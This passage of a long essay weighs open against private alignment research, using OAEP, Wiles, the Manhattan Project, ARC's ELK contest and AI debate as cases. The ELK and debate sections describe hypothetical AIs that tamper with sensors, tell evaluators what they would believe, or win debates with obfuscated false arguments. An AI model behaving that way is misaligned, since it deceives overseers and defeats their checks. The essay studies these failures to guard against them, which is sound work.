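Bellare and Rogaway proved that OAEP has a property called plaintext awareness, which roughly means that nobody can produce a valid encrypted message without already knowing what it says. Attackers would then seem to gain nothing by having messages decrypted, since they would only learn what they already knew. Bellare and Rogaway said that plaintext awareness implied security against this kind of attack, but they didn't prove it.

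In *OAEP Reconsidered*, Shoup (2000) pointed out a gap in the original security proof for the OAEP encryption scheme. The proof covered attackers who make up messages from scratch, but not those who start from an intercepted one. If such an attacker can flip a few known bits of the hidden text without reading it, the result is a different message, which the key's owner will agree to decrypt. The attacker then flips the same bits back in the decrypted text and reads the original.

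Bellare and Rogaway had proved security only against a "lunchtime attack", in which the attacker loses access to decryption before intercepting the message. Shoup remarks that this definition may seem natural but isn't enough for many applications. Anyone who had quietly settled for it would have removed the false step from the proof but left a specification too weak for those applications.

Shoup also showed that the usual sort of proof couldn't fill the gap. Such a proof would have to work for every function that is hard to reverse, but he constructed an artificial mathematical setting in which OAEP is insecure with some of these functions. He offered a modified scheme, OAEP+, with a complete proof.

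The standard turned out to be secure anyway, "essentially by accident, rather than by design". RSA has special algebraic properties that block the attack, at least under Bellare and Rogaway's idealised assumptions. Shoup proved this for one version of RSA, and other cryptographers soon extended the result to the rest. But their proof gave a weaker guarantee at typical key sizes than the proof for OAEP+.

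This case supports open work, though less strongly than one might expect. Shoup had no part in designing OAEP, and he could find the gap because its designers had published their argument. But by then the argument had been public for six years, and companies were using the scheme to protect real secrets. In 1998 Bellare, Rogaway and two colleagues returned to the subject with a stricter definition of plaintext awareness. They correctly proved that the new property was sufficient, but they called OAEP "plaintext aware" without showing that it had this property, so even the experts who knew the scheme best missed the gap. Published versions of the repaired proof also had minor errors, which *Beyond Provable Security* corrected with a machine-checked proof fifteen years after OAEP first appeared.

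Alignment theory has far fewer expert readers than cryptography, and nobody earns a living by finding flaws in it. If an alignment proof has been online for six years without an objection, the reason may be that no one like Shoup has checked it.

### Seven years in an attic

Andrew Wiles is probably the best example for people who believe in solitary work. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. In 1986 Ken Ribet showed that the theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves. Wiles then spent about seven years, mostly in his attic study, trying to prove enough of the conjecture to establish the theorem, and told almost nobody.

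In early 1993 Wiles confided in Nick Katz, a colleague at Princeton. He presented a difficult part of the argument as a graduate lecture course so that Katz could check it. The students didn't know what the calculations were for and gradually stopped coming, until only Katz was left. Katz found nothing seriously wrong, and Wiles announced the proof at a conference in Cambridge that June.

Katz was also one of the journal's referees. This time he read his part of the manuscript line by line and emailed Wiles whenever he didn't understand something. Wiles could answer most of the questions quickly, but in August one exposed a gap. Wiles needed to show that an algebraic object could not exceed a particular size, and his argument didn't do so. Katz had heard the same method in the lectures without noticing the problem. Listening to a colleague explain a proof is evidently a much weaker test than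 being responsible for every line of it.

Wiles tried for months to repair the proof himself. In January 1994 he brought in Richard Taylor, a former student, and that September Wiles saw how to combine the failed method with one he had abandoned years earlier. The corrected proof appeared in 1995.

Wiles did most of the creative work alone, and he may well have been right that publicity would have distracted him. He resisted calls to release the manuscript while he was repairing it. His case supports a long period of solitude followed by careful reading by a few experts, but it doesn't show that the experts have to be strangers or that the work has to be done in public. It also shows that an exceptionally able and careful person can spend seven years on an argument and wrongly believe it is finished.

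Wiles had advantages that an alignment theorist would lack. He built on decades of published mathematics, and his referees were experts in methods that already existed. Everyone agreed on what the theorem said, so there was no risk of a specification error. Nobody was going to act on the result. If the proof he announced in June 1993 had been that an AI was safe, somebody could have switched the AI on in July, a month before Katz asked his question.

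### How many readers it takes

The usual argument for publishing is that more readers are more likely to catch an error, and it seems very strong. Suppose a proof contains one serious error, and each reader independently has a 30% chance of noticing it. The probability that one reader will miss the error is 0.7, and the probability that ten readers will all miss it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03.

However, readers with similar backgrounds aren't really independent. If 20% of serious errors are invisible to everyone who shares the author's assumptions, the chance that an error survives *n* such readers is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7ⁿ.

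| Readers | Error survives if readers are independent | Error survives if 20% of errors are invisible to them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 76% |
| 3 | 34% | 47% |
| 5 | 17% | 33% |
| 10 | 3% | 22% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 20% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few readers. After ten, another ten with the same assumptions reduce the risk of an undetected error only from 22% to 20%. A single reader with different assumptions, who has a 30% chance of catching any remaining error, would instead reduce it from 22% to about 16%. A private group can probably find its first five readers easily, but it will have more difficulty finding one with different assumptions, because it tends to recruit people who already find its approach convincing.

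Publishing doesn't automatically solve this, since a whole field can have the same blind spot. Rogaway (2016), in *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography*, argued that what cryptographers work on reflects their community's sensibilities more than the subject the community sets out to study. He had some experience of what such a community can miss, having co-designed OAEP.

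Even a lone researcher with very good judgment can be certain of a solution that is probably wrong. As a rough illustration, suppose that 100 of 10,000 proposed solutions to the core problem are correct, and that the people who proposed them become certain of 95% of the correct ones and only 10% of the incorrect ones. They are then certain of 95 correct solutions and 990 incorrect ones, so a solution its author is certain about has only about a 9% chance of being correct.

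If ten independent readers check each of these solutions, and never reject a correct one, about 28 incorrect solutions still pass, and the chance that a passing solution is correct rises to 77%. If a fifth of the errors are ones that no reader can detect, about 220 incorrect solutions pass and the chance is only 30%. The starting figure of one in a hundred is a guess, and it should be higher for someone with an excellent record. But a person working alone on an unsolved problem should be suspicious of feeling certain, even if their judgment is usually good.

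A theory can also look better than it is because few people have criticized it. Dai raised this worry when someone rated Paul Christiano's approach as more promising than MIRI's. He estimated that Christiano's approach had received at most a tenth as much online discussion, so it might have looked better only because fewer people had tried to find its problems. Some people, including MIRI staff, had apparently looked into it without writing down their criticisms. A theory that only a small team has seen has the same advantage over published ones.

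### Secrecy with many readers

A secret project can have many internal critics if it is large enough. The usual example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. As Shulman mentioned in his exchange with Dai, it had 21 past or future Nobel laureates. The army wanted to tell each scientist only what their own job required, but J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, insisted on regular meetings where its scientists could discuss all of its work.

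In 1944, Emilio Segrè's group found that plutonium from reactors underwent spontaneous fission much more often than the bomb's designers had assumed. The bomb they were planning would have blown itself apart before most of the plutonium could react. The laboratory gave up that design within months, reorganised around a different one, and tested it in the New Mexico desert in July 1945.

The Manhattan Project caught a false assumption about the real world without publishing anything. But it did so by measuring plutonium, and an alignment theorist can't measure a system that doesn't exist. The project also employed a large share of the Western physicists who could have criticised it from outside, whereas MIRI never employed nearly as large a share of the people who could have checked its work. The project's size also made secrecy harder to keep. Several of its members passed information to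 the Soviet Union, some because they believed it was right.

Even a large group of experts can share a mistake. In 1954 American weapons designers, working in secret, tested a hydrogen bomb they expected to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, mainly because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel was almost inert. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The designers discovered the error only when they set off the bomb, though outsiders might not have caught it either.

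In *The Weapon of Openness* (1989), the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued that successes like the Manhattan Project are misleading because the damage from secrecy builds up. He distinguished ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, from "cherished errors", which powerful people protect for reasons of prestige, politics or money. In open science, rivals attack cherished errors at meetings and in journals. In a secret project, nobody can call in an outside expert to settle the argument, so the side with more political strength tends to win. Managers who don't answer to outsiders also become more tolerant of waste and delay, and the organisation carries these habits into its next project.

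Kantrowitz thought secrecy could work well for a short time in an emergency, because the people involved still had the habits they learned in open science. This would explain why secrecy worked for the Manhattan Project. It also suggests that a few years of private work are less risky for someone who has published for a decade, as Wiles had, than for someone who has never had to answer a hostile referee.

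The essay offers few examples, and the record of secret organisations doesn't clearly support its argument. The US National Security Agency (NSA) seems to have known about differential cryptanalysis, an important way to break ciphers, years before academics published it. The agency had been working in secret for decades by then. Companies also develop products in private without obviously decaying, although they eventually have to sell them to people who can refuse. Kantrowitz drew the opposite lesson from the NSA. A former director had objected to open research in cryptography because a handful of mathematicians might reveal weaknesses to other countries. Kantrowitz took this as an admission that a few people working openly could find things that those countries' best secret efforts would miss.

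Secrecy clearly has drawbacks, but it is much less certain that they keep growing. MIRI's leaders abandoned their favourite private project, so at least one closed group was able to give up an idea it valued.

### Readers who don't understand the problem

More readers help only if they can tell a real error from their own misunderstanding. In the discussion under *Q&A with new Executive Director of Singularity Institute*, Dai urged Muehlhauser to publish the reasoning behind the institute's strategy, partly so that outsiders could find mistakes in it. Muehlhauser answered that he would learn more from an hour each with Christiano and the philosopher Nick Bostrom than from four hours spent writing up his thoughts so that "passersby" could comment. He thought people needed a great deal of effort to become informed enough to give useful advice, and he worried that those without the background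 would decide he was crazy.

They were talking about strategy, but the same objection applies to theory, and it has some merit. Suppose 1,000 people open an essay, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of noticing a serious error. The chance that they all miss it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. With three careful colleagues who each have a 30% chance of catching it, the chance that they all miss it is slightly lower, at 34%.

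The strangers also take up more of the author's time. If they send 200 objections and 4 are right, an author who spends fifteen minutes on each will need 50 hours to find the 4 errors. That time is well spent if one of the errors would have been fatal, but few people could spend that long on every draft. An author who gets tired of bad objections may also begin to ignore the good ones.

Dai suggested that Muehlhauser explain his ideas as he would to Christiano and Bostrom, and let readers who understood answer the questions of those who didn't. LessWrong's discussions of decision theory had worked this way. Dai thought they had made significant progress and created a group of interested people, some of whom became the institute's research associates. Muehlhauser doubted that discussions of strategy would go as well, because people could see results in decision theory but might never know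 which strategy had been better. Another participant thought that even the decision theory results were tenuous and had mostly clarified what the problem was.

Anna Salamon, who also worked at the institute, agreed with Dai that public discussion could help. She admitted that she had used some of the same excuses, including that it would take too long to explain everything, when her actual reason was to avoid alienating people and starting conflicts. An author who complains about noise may have similar motives, and may not be the best judge of which objections count as noise.

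An author may not have thought to ask some of the readers they most need. According to Shulman, the philosopher David Chalmers considered the institute's decision theory a major advance, but was frustrated that the institute hadn't done more to tell academic philosophers and decision theorists about it. These academics had spent their careers on closely related problems, and many would have known how to look for a mistake.

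## What has public criticism of alignment theory achieved, and where does it fall short?

Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory. In its first year, ARC published a problem it couldn't solve, along with its own failed attempts, and then offered money to anyone who could do better. This was nearly the opposite of what MIRI had done in 2018.

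ARC called the problem of training an AI to report what it knows, even when people cannot check the answer, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

### A diamond and a camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary vault that protects a diamond to explain the problem. An AI operates the vault's locks, sensors and other machinery. It considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the vault's camera would show after each one, and picks a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Many sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so people judge only the video.

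A sequence of actions might look good on video because it stops a thief, or because it replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera. The AI predicts the video correctly in all these cases, so it presumably has some internal representation of what really happens, and the developers would like to ask it about that.

To do this, they add a "reporter", a second part of the model that reads its internal calculations and answers questions in ordinary language. They train the reporter on simple cases where people are sure what happened, and hope it will also answer honestly in complicated ones.

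Two very different reporters would get a perfect score in this training. One, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, translates the AI's own picture of the world into human terms. The other, the human simulator, works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that.

| What happens in the vault | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
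|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays and the camera works | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No |
| A thief takes it and the camera shows a false picture | No | Yes |

Only the last case distinguishes them, and the developers can't train on it because they would label it wrongly themselves. If they include some wrong labels by accident, training will favour the human simulator, because it copies people's mistakes.

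### Proposing and breaking

ARC's method resembles a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and the breaker describes a situation in which that training could produce a dishonest reporter. The situation can be unlikely, but it has to be possible, and the AI has to give a plainly wrong answer to a question it understands even though it knows the right answer. The builder then has to either argue that the situation makes no sense or propose something else.

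The 2021 report went through several rounds, including these:

1. One person operates the vault and tries to fool the others. The operator knows what really happened and can label it correctly. But a reporter could do well by imitating a very thorough person who checks for every trick a human might think of. It would still miss a trick based on physics that no human knows.
2. AI assistants teach people that physics. But it may take far more computation to explain something in human terms than it took the vault's AI to learn it, so the assistants may never catch up.
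3. The developers search directly for whatever model of the world would help people predict the videos best. The best model might not contain anything that corresponds to a diamond, in which case people couldn't use it to say where the diamond is.

ARC wanted a method that would work in the worst case, because one that works for human-level AI might fail soon afterwards and leave no time to find another. It also thought simple imaginary cases were quicker to work with than experiments on messy real systems.

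This is a good way to criticise theory in a field with few decisive experiments. Anyone who understands the rules can act as the breaker, and a written counterexample saves later readers from trying the same thing. But a proposal that survives has been tested only against the situations people thought of. The method also discards ideas that might work on the systems people build. One commenter on the contest results said this "locks out the most promising directions". The commenter argued that, since training data never determines a unique model, a solution must assume something about the model's structure and can't work for every model one might imagine.

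### Paying for ideas

When the Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced its ELK report in *ARC's first technical report*, it said it would answer questions throughout December 2021, "no matter how basic or confused". In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, it then offered $5,000 to $50,000 for new proposals and gave a total of $11,000 to four people who had already made suggestions.

One of those four thought he would have been about half as likely to have his idea if he hadn't read an earlier comment by Scott Viteri. In a comment under *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, he explained that he had suggested giving Viteri a quarter of the money based on the Shapley value, which averages what each person adds over every order in which they could have joined. Viteri's comment alone would have produced nothing, but it raised the other person's chance from a half to one, so the average of what it added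 is a quarter. People rarely divide credit this carefully, but public discussions make it possible because everyone can see who said what first.

*ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) assessed 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. By the end of the contest, ARC had received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of up to $20,000 each and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000.

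A proposal could win by getting past the counterexamples that ARC had already published, even if ARC then found a new one. These four approaches give an idea of the entries:

| Proposal | Why it might work | ARC's counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with what is happening inside the AI | The human simulator answers the same way whenever the video looks the same | The reporter varies its answers at random |
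| Reward answers that help another AI do a task | Honest answers contain useful information | The reporter hides useful information in its wording or in answers nobody can check |
| Penalise sudden changes in answers when the AI's internal state has changed only slightly | A human simulator changes its answer abruptly once tampering becomes too fast for the camera to catch | The AI may store facts as sentences, where adding "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning |
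| Train reporters for a series of gradually more capable AIs | An honest reporter for a simple AI may need only small changes to stay honest | A more capable AI may begin to represent the world in an entirely new way |

ARC was surprised by how many good entries it received, and several contained tricks or counterexamples it hadn't seen. But most explored approaches ARC had already considered. It had underestimated how often people would come up with the same ideas.

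This convergence could mean that the easy ideas had mostly run out, or it could have arisen because the entrants had all read the same report and didn't necessarily see each other's work. They sent their proposals to ARC as shared documents, and ARC later published summaries covering about 90% of them. Letting everyone read each entry as it arrived might have reduced duplication, but it would also have given people competing for money a reason to wait and copy.

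The contest did reach people without much technical training. One entrant had never written machine learning code or read a textbook on the subject. After spending 20 to 30 hours on the problem, they submitted proposals that would have won $15,000 if the entrant had been eligible for a prize. A private group would be unlikely to hire someone with that background, even if it knew about them.

Even a group that wants outside ideas can be overwhelmed by a couple of hundred of them. Reading all the contest entries took ARC a lot of work. ARC admitted that its standards had varied between the two halves of the contest and that it had no doubt made mistakes, which it didn't have time to correct.

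### What remained unsolved

None of the winning entries solved the problem. Mark Xu, who co-wrote the report, said after the contest that ARC had spent about nine months on ELK and had mostly ruled out a "simple trick". He put the chance of a complete worst-case solution at perhaps one in three. No such solution appears to have been found since.

Other groups did take up the problem. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a project to study it in real models, and other researchers built benchmarks for detecting when an AI tampers with measurements.

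In 2026, Friedl, Ward and colleagues turned part of ARC's original argument into a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their example, an AI learns to judge whether computer code is correct from examples that an engineer has labelled, all of them correctly. The AI could learn to predict either whether code is correct or what the engineer would say. Both lead to the same answers in training, but to different answers about code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice.

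The theorem concerns training methods that select AIs only by their behaviour and treat all AIs that perform equally well in training equally. Such a method can't guarantee an honest AI if there is any situation outside training in which the evaluator would make a mistake. It may instead produce an AI that says whatever the evaluator would believe. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict, every AI that gets the highest possible score will be dishonest.

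This result is less discouraging than the paper's title suggests. The theorem shows that dishonesty is possible, not that it is likely. It also doesn't cover methods that look inside the AI, or that favour some kinds of reporter for reasons other than their answers. Most of the contest entries in the table above tried one of these approaches. Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the AI divide the world into the same variables. This avoids the difficulty of an AI with no concept of a diamond, which ARC had considered a crucial part of the problem.

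Still, they wrote that the field had lacked a precise framework for the problem until then. ARC collected 197 proposals within about two months of opening its contest, but this exact statement of what one large class of methods can't do took more than four years. Public attention seems much better at producing ideas than at getting someone to do the slow work of making them exact.

### A critic from inside ARC

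ARC's later research was harder for outsiders to criticise, even though ARC had no policy of secrecy like MIRI's. David Matolcsi, who worked there from October 2023 to January 2025, noticed that many of the key questions had never been written down. He volunteered to write them up, with ARC's encouragement, but kept putting it off because he could never explain the plan in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Xu. He published his account after he left, in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), and partly blamed himself for how little ARC had told the public.

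By then ARC was looking for mechanistic explanations of neural networks, which derive a network's behaviour from how it works rather than from running it many times. ARC hoped these explanations would reveal when an AI was behaving well only because it was in training.

Matolcsi doubted that this could work. Some facts a language model learns, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack", have no deeper explanation, so an explanation of the model has to take them as given. But if "the model behaves well when people ask it to" can also be taken as given, the explanation will miss the deception it was supposed to reveal. He saw no clear way to decide which facts needed explaining.

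One researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) at first replied that this question could wait. After more thought and talking to others, the researcher agreed that ARC couldn't avoid the question in any realistic use and should probably work on both problems at once. ARC also recommended Matolcsi's posts to its readers in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*.

In 2026, someone who had returned to ARC gave a longer answer. In 2025, ARC had expected to treat some logical facts as given, such as the rule that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. By 2026, it thought it should explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system, and accept facts as given only when they came from outside data. The writer called the new answers "less ambiguous, more falsifiable" but didn't say whether the criticism had caused the change.

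Matolcsi, the person best placed to judge the new answer, thanked the author but said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond properly. He had needed more than a year inside ARC to write his criticism, so few outsiders could have written it. Publishing a plan isn't enough to get useful criticism if only the people who made it understand it well.

### How debate failed

The second major line of public research began in 2018, when Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei, all then at OpenAI, published *AI safety via debate*. They proposed training two AIs to argue for different answers to a question while a human judge decides which wins. They hoped it would be harder to tell a convincing lie than to refute one. If so, the AIs would learn to tell the truth, even about things the judge couldn't work out alone.

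Debate might help because the judge doesn't have to check every claim. Suppose a claim depends on ten smaller claims, each of which depends on ten more, and so on for six levels. A person can't check all million claims at the bottom, but in a debate the critic can choose the claim it thinks is false at each level, so the judge has to check only one claim at the bottom.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei made this precise using complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory a problem requires. A judge with limited time who reads a proposed solution can check answers to problems in the class NP. The same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE with the help of two perfect debaters. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, and most experts believe it is much larger than NP.

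"AI Safety via Debate" also reports a small experiment with handwritten digits. The judge was a simple image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when two debaters who could see the whole picture took turns choosing them.

Perfect debaters always know which claim is false, but Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested debate with human debaters, often on physics questions. At first, dishonest debaters could win by being vague or by changing what their words meant. Better rules helped, for example by letting each side pin down what the other had meant earlier. In *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020), they reported a flaw that new rules hadn't fixed.

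Suppose a dishonest debater presents a 100-step argument in which every step looks plausible but exactly one is wrong. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false but can't find the mistake. If they challenge a step at random, they have a 99% chance of picking a sound one and losing the debate.

The judge can't distrust every long argument, because some true conclusions need one. The judge also can't accept the complaint that there must be a mistake somewhere, since a dishonest critic could say this about a good argument. Even a liar who makes a flawed argument may not know where the mistake is.

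For example, a computer can quickly show that a very large number isn't prime without finding any of its factors. A dishonest debater could claim that the number is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges, and assert that each range contains none. The honest debater knows that at least one of these assertions is false, but may need longer than the age of the universe to find out which. Here the honest debater could win by showing the judge the quick test, but the problem is worse when they know the truth for reasons the judge can't check.

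### How the repair works

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras changed what the critic has to do. One AI, the prover, divides a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true, instead of having to name a false one. The prover then picks one of these estimates and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

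In the 100-step example, the estimator can give each step a 99% chance of being true, which is the right confidence for someone who knows that one step is wrong but has no idea which. These estimates imply one false step on average, so they give little support to a conclusion that needs every step to be true. A dishonest prover who can't find the mistake either will have trouble showing that any estimate is far off. They would gain very little by picking a step at random and arguing that it deserves 100%.

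An honest prover with a sound 100-step argument has the same difficulty. If the estimator gives each true step a probability of 99%, the conclusion again looks doubtful, and correcting one estimate hardly helps. The repair therefore works only for stable arguments, meaning those in which small errors in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't make much difference to the main one. A long argument in which every step must hold often isn't stable, while one that rests on 100 separate measurements could be if any 60 of them would be enough.

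The theorem says that, for stable arguments, an honest debater can win without needing vastly more computing power than its opponent. To rely on this in practice, developers would need several other things to be true:

- The important questions must have stable arguments, and the prover must be able to find them.
- Training must actually produce debaters that play nearly as well as the theorem assumes.
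- People must judge the small claims at the end of the debate correctly, or at least not make mistakes that a debater can exploit.
- The AI must stay honest when nobody is running a debate.

ELK is relevant to that last condition. In the second round of ARC's game, Christiano and colleagues assumed that debate and similar methods worked as well as anyone could hope. They still found a counterexample, because even a perfect debate might not teach people everything the vault's AI had learned.

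Debate is a good example of open criticism, but its critics weren't outsiders. Christiano and Irving both helped propose the method, and Christiano also helped find the flaw that Irving helped repair. Barnes and Christiano were both at OpenAI when they ran the experiments, so a private team with the same people might have found the flaw just as quickly.

Publication mattered more after those people left. Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind and then became chief scientist at UK AISI, while Christiano started ARC. Because the proposal and its flaw were public, Irving could keep working on them with people who had never worked at OpenAI. Someone who leaves MIRI can't do that with its unpublished research from 2017. Even so, it took about five years to partially repair the flaw.

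### What most papers get

ELK and debate received far more scrutiny than most alignment theory. ARC spent $274,000 on prizes for ELK, and OpenAI employed people to look for problems with debate. A theorist with an ordinary paper has to rely on forums, conferences and journals.

Criticism comes fastest on the Alignment Forum, where readers can comment within hours. Reviewers of non-members' posts mainly judge whether a post belongs there and don't check every step of a proof. A popular post may get detailed criticism from several experts, while an unpopular one may get none. LessWrong also holds an annual review, in which members reconsider and vote on posts that are at least a year old. This corrects for some early enthusiasm, but members usually nominate only posts that have already been noticed.

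Machine learning conferences assign reviewers to nearly every paper. According to the organisers of the Alignment Journal, these reviewers are often rushed and poorly motivated, and the conferences put too much weight on short-term gains in capability, such as better benchmark scores. A theorem about when an AI might lie doesn't improve a benchmark score. Traditional journals can provide more careful reviewers, but they are slow, and their reviewers may know nothing about the problem an alignment paper addresses.

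The organisers were starting a rival to these venues, so they had a reason to emphasise the venues' faults. But each criticism is plausible, and the organisers had already tried an alternative.

### Paying reviewers

ODYSSEY, the 2025 conference in the ILIAD series, offered reviewers $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. One reviewer of each accepted paper could earn another $100 by writing a "reviewer abstract", a short public guide to the paper's strengths, its weaknesses and who should read it. The average paper had 2.5 reviews at about $300 each, so the total with the abstract came to about $850. The money from the ELK contest would have paid for reviews of more than 300 papers at that price.

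The organisers had worried that authors and reviewers would fight over the abstracts, but there was very little conflict. The first reviews arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to respond to authors after the conference. The organisers couldn't tell whether this was because the payment depended on the first report or because there was no longer a deadline. When they described the experiment, they hadn't yet paid the reviewers or asked them what they thought of it. They also hadn't compared the reviews with unpaid ones, so nobody knows whether the money led reviewers to find more mistakes.

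The Alignment Journal plans to build on this. Its organisers expect to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 a review and about $3,000 a paper. Under one possible scheme, a reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 a page, double that for an excellent review, and another $100 for each week the review is early. Writing the reviewer abstract would add $300. For a 20-page paper, an ordinary review submitted a week early would earn $600. A reviewer who submitted an excellent review two weeks early and also wrote the abstract would earn $1,500.

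A review fee of $3,000 is high, but it is small compared with the cost of the research. The organisers estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, mostly in salaries, so paying $3,000 to find out whether it is right adds between 1.5% and 6%.

The journal also plans to announce submissions publicly, so anyone can volunteer to review one. Reviewers will be anonymous while they discuss the paper, which should let junior researchers criticise senior ones more freely. If the journal accepts the paper, it will normally publish the reviewers' names.

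Readers learn much less about rejected papers under this arrangement. Reviewer abstracts appear only with accepted work, so if a reviewer finds a fatal flaw and the author withdraws the paper, the next person to try the same approach may never hear about the flaw. ARC handled this better in its contest by publishing the counterexamples to failed proposals. The journal may let reviewers post their comments elsewhere, but they would have to choose to do so.

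When the Alignment Journal's organisers announced it, they expected the first submissions in April 2026 at the earliest and hoped to cut the time from submission to publication to about a month. As of early October, it doesn't appear to have published any papers. The organisers have said that the project could fail, and that it might create a "status-chasing bottleneck" or waste researchers' time.

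### Fashion and depth

Critics of public research might reply that better reviewing won't help if public venues reward the wrong work. Researchers who need readers, jobs and grants will choose problems that other people already find interesting and can judge quickly. Someone with a deep but half-formed idea will go several years with little to show and may give up on it.

This is partly true. The vault made ELK easy to understand, and the contest's rules made it easy to tell whether an entry had got past the known counterexamples. Someone who thought ARC had misunderstood the whole problem could not have usefully entered. After the Alignment Journal was announced, a commenter asked if it would accept very speculative philosophy, including work that wasn't yet clear even to its author. The commenter thought most key questions in alignment were of this kind. An organiser was sympathetic, and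 said there was no point in starting a journal that excluded the work that mattered. But the organiser also worried that a new journal could lose credibility by publishing in fields with less objective standards, and said it could cover only subjects for which it had a good editor.

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director similarly argues that the safety community undervalues ambitious theory. The director divides most current alignment research into three groups: shaping how models generalise from their training, preventing them from doing harm, and detecting misalignment. The director thinks all three might stop working at about the same time, and estimates a 20% to 30% chance that existing methods will break down before broadly superhuman AI arrives. In that case the field would badly need an approach that didn't depend on them. The director gives ARC only about a 10% chance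 of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, but considers the attempt well worthwhile. The post was also a recruitment notice, so the director had a strong incentive to say that others were neglecting ARC's kind of work.

Private research is subject to fashion too. In a small organisation, people tend to work on whatever its leaders find exciting, as MIRI's staff did from 2017 to 2020. If the leaders are wrong, researchers may have nobody else to turn to for support. In a public field, someone with an unpopular idea can at least look for another funder or a few interested readers.

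The objection is about who pays for the early years of a difficult project. Secrecy doesn't fund those years, but a long grant or a secure job can. A researcher with either can spend three years on a confused idea, post occasional notes that almost nobody reads, and submit a paper when there is something definite for a reviewer to check. ARC has worked in roughly this way, and its researchers could abandon most of their 2021 proposals because their salaries didn't depend on any proposal being right.

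## What do studies of science say about lone, small-team and open work?

Alignment theory has too few researchers and too few agreed successes for anyone to compare its lone workers with its teams. Researchers who study other fields can draw on millions of papers and patents, and some have run experiments in which people shared more or less of their work. These studies apply to alignment theory only to the extent that the work studied resembles it.

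### Lone inventors

Famous solitary discoverers like Faraday are poor evidence for working alone, because we rarely hear about the people who worked alone and failed. Jasjit Singh and Lee Fleming included both successes and failures in *Lone Inventors as Sources of Breakthroughs* (2010), which compared more than half a million patents by lone inventors and teams. They judged each patent by how often later patents cited it.

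Singh and Fleming found that lone inventors were more likely to produce very poor inventions and less likely to produce breakthroughs, especially if they didn't belong to an organisation. One might have expected more breakthroughs as well as more failures, since nobody talks lone inventors out of strange ideas.

Singh and Fleming suggested that a team has more ideas to combine than a lone inventor and that its members reject more of the bad ones. The variety of the members' technical experience and the number of people they had worked with elsewhere each explained part of the difference between teams and lone inventors. Varied experience did more to prevent poor inventions than to produce breakthroughs. This result is useful to alignment theorists, who have particular reason to fear a bad idea that looks good to its author.

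However, the study did not randomly assign inventors to work alone or together. Companies may give their most promising projects to teams, and a team's members have more colleagues who might cite them later. The study also leaves out unpatented ideas, which probably include most of the failures.

Tian Heong Chan and colleagues at the business school INSEAD later found an exception when they examined more than a million US patents. According to Goizueta Business School's *Innovation*, they concluded that whether a team does better depends on how far the invention can be divided into separate pieces of work. When an invention couldn't be divided, lone inventors who had collaborated in the past could outperform teams.

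This somewhat supports the idea that a theory whose parts all depend on one another should come from one person. But the successful solo researchers had first learned from other people, and they gained more from past collaboration than teams did. The finding supports letting an experienced researcher work alone for a few years more than it supports working alone for a whole career.

### Do small teams make more original discoveries?

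The best-known study of team size is *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, which Wu, Wang and Evans published in *Nature* in 2019. They analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014 to distinguish work that sends a field in a new direction from work that extends what the field is already doing.

Their measure, the disruption index, depends on what later authors cite. If later papers cite a paper without citing the works it built on, it has apparently replaced them. If they cite it together with those works, it has apparently developed them. The formula is

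*D* = (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*),

where *F* is the number of later papers that cite only the paper in question, *B* is the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and *R* is the number that cite only its references. The index runs from −1 to 1. For example, if 30 later papers cite only the paper, 10 cite both and 60 cite only its references, *D* is (30 − 10)/100, or 0.2.

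In a 2017 preprint, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, Wu and colleagues reported that solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper among the most cited 5%, but solo papers were 72% more likely to be among the most disruptive 5%. The average disruption score fell steadily as teams grew. Small teams also drew on older and less popular work, and other researchers took longer to notice their papers.

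Part of the pattern arises because small and large teams have different kinds of people or work on different subjects. When Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist and controlled for the papers' content, nearly two thirds of the effect remained.

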